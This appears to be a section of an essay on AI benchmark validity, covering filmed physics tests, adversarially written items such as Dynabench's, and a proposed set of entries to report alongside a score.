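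Recordings remove the engine's errors from the answer key and extend coverage to materials that are hard to simulate. They don't narrow the frequency gap, because Motamed and colleagues staged the scenes and chose unusual ones, such as a rubber duck interrupting a line of dominoes, so that models couldn't rely on memory. The key also records what happened instead of what people expect, so for testing human-like prediction it has the same limitation as Physion's key.

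Filmed tests can also measure inaccurately. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found that 34.8% of the 198 test videos had unclear prompts. One prompt omitted the speed of a tennis ball rolling towards a duck. In 29.8% of the videos, the scoring method also picked up movement unrelated to the physical effect, such as the motion of the apparatus. After the researchers corrected both problems and changed how they combined the scores, 4 of the 15 possible pairs among six models switched order, and the top-ranked model fell to third.

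A designer's expectations can also affect which recordings go into the test. Mak and colleagues took their principles from a school physics textbook and excluded videos that were ambiguous, unstable or deviated from "expected dynamics". Excluding these videos makes the answers clear, but it also removes the scenes most likely to show that the designers had overlooked something, such as friction or a slightly uneven table.

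### Items written to defeat current systems

On Dynabench, an online platform that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, people try to write questions that a current model gets wrong, and other people check the answers. Contributors can write about anything they can put into words, which narrows the coverage gap, and the checking narrows the key gap. Ullman's altered stories show that one person can quickly find variables that a template holds fixed.

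The frequency gap gets wider because the platform selects for failures. Suppose 95% of everyday situations are of a common kind, which the current model handles correctly 95% of the time, and 5% are of a rare kind, which it handles correctly 40% of the time. If contributors tried situations at their everyday rates and kept only the model's errors, the rare kind would make up 0.03 ÷ (0.0475 + 0.03), or about 39%, of the test. The current model would score zero by construction, and another model could score much higher just because its weaknesses were different.

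Training on such items may not help with ordinary ones either. In 2021, Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues trained question-answering models on questions written to defeat a model. These models did better on other such questions than models trained on ordinary questions, but worse on a varied set of other tests. Such items are therefore good for discovering missing variables, but to estimate how often a system fails in everyday life, an evaluator would have to add those variables to a test at realistic frequencies.

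### What to report with a score

All these remedies leave gaps, so readers need to know what a test contains and where its answers came from. Five entries would cover most of what they need. The example describes the toy generator and uses invented figures for the human and diary studies.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Variables | Two people, an object, two containers, and whether the first person leaves. Only the last decides between the containers. |
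| Frequencies | The first person leaves in 50% of stories. The designer chose this figure, and no record of real frequencies exists. |
| Source of the key | One rule written by the designer, with no human answers. |
| Measured human agreement | Thirty adults answered each of 200 stories. Most disagreed with the key on 10 stories, all of which remain in the test. |
| Known omissions | Messages, guesses, habits and tact. The generator could express 45% of 600 diary situations from adults in one city. |

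The entry on human agreement should give the number of items on which most people disagreed with the answer key, because an average over individual answers can hide this. It should also list any items or participants that researchers removed. Ying and colleagues point out that benchmarks often exclude items on which people disagree, which makes agreement look higher than it would on everyday material.

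*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results for each item, which would let outsiders recalculate a score with different frequencies or without disputed items. A team that keeps its generator private to prevent models from training on it could still publish the five entries, though outsiders would have to take them on trust. Even without human data, the score from a clearly reported generated test can show how well a system handles a known set of scenarios. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls many benchmarks "largely useless" because they lack evidence of validity, but that is too harsh for such a test.
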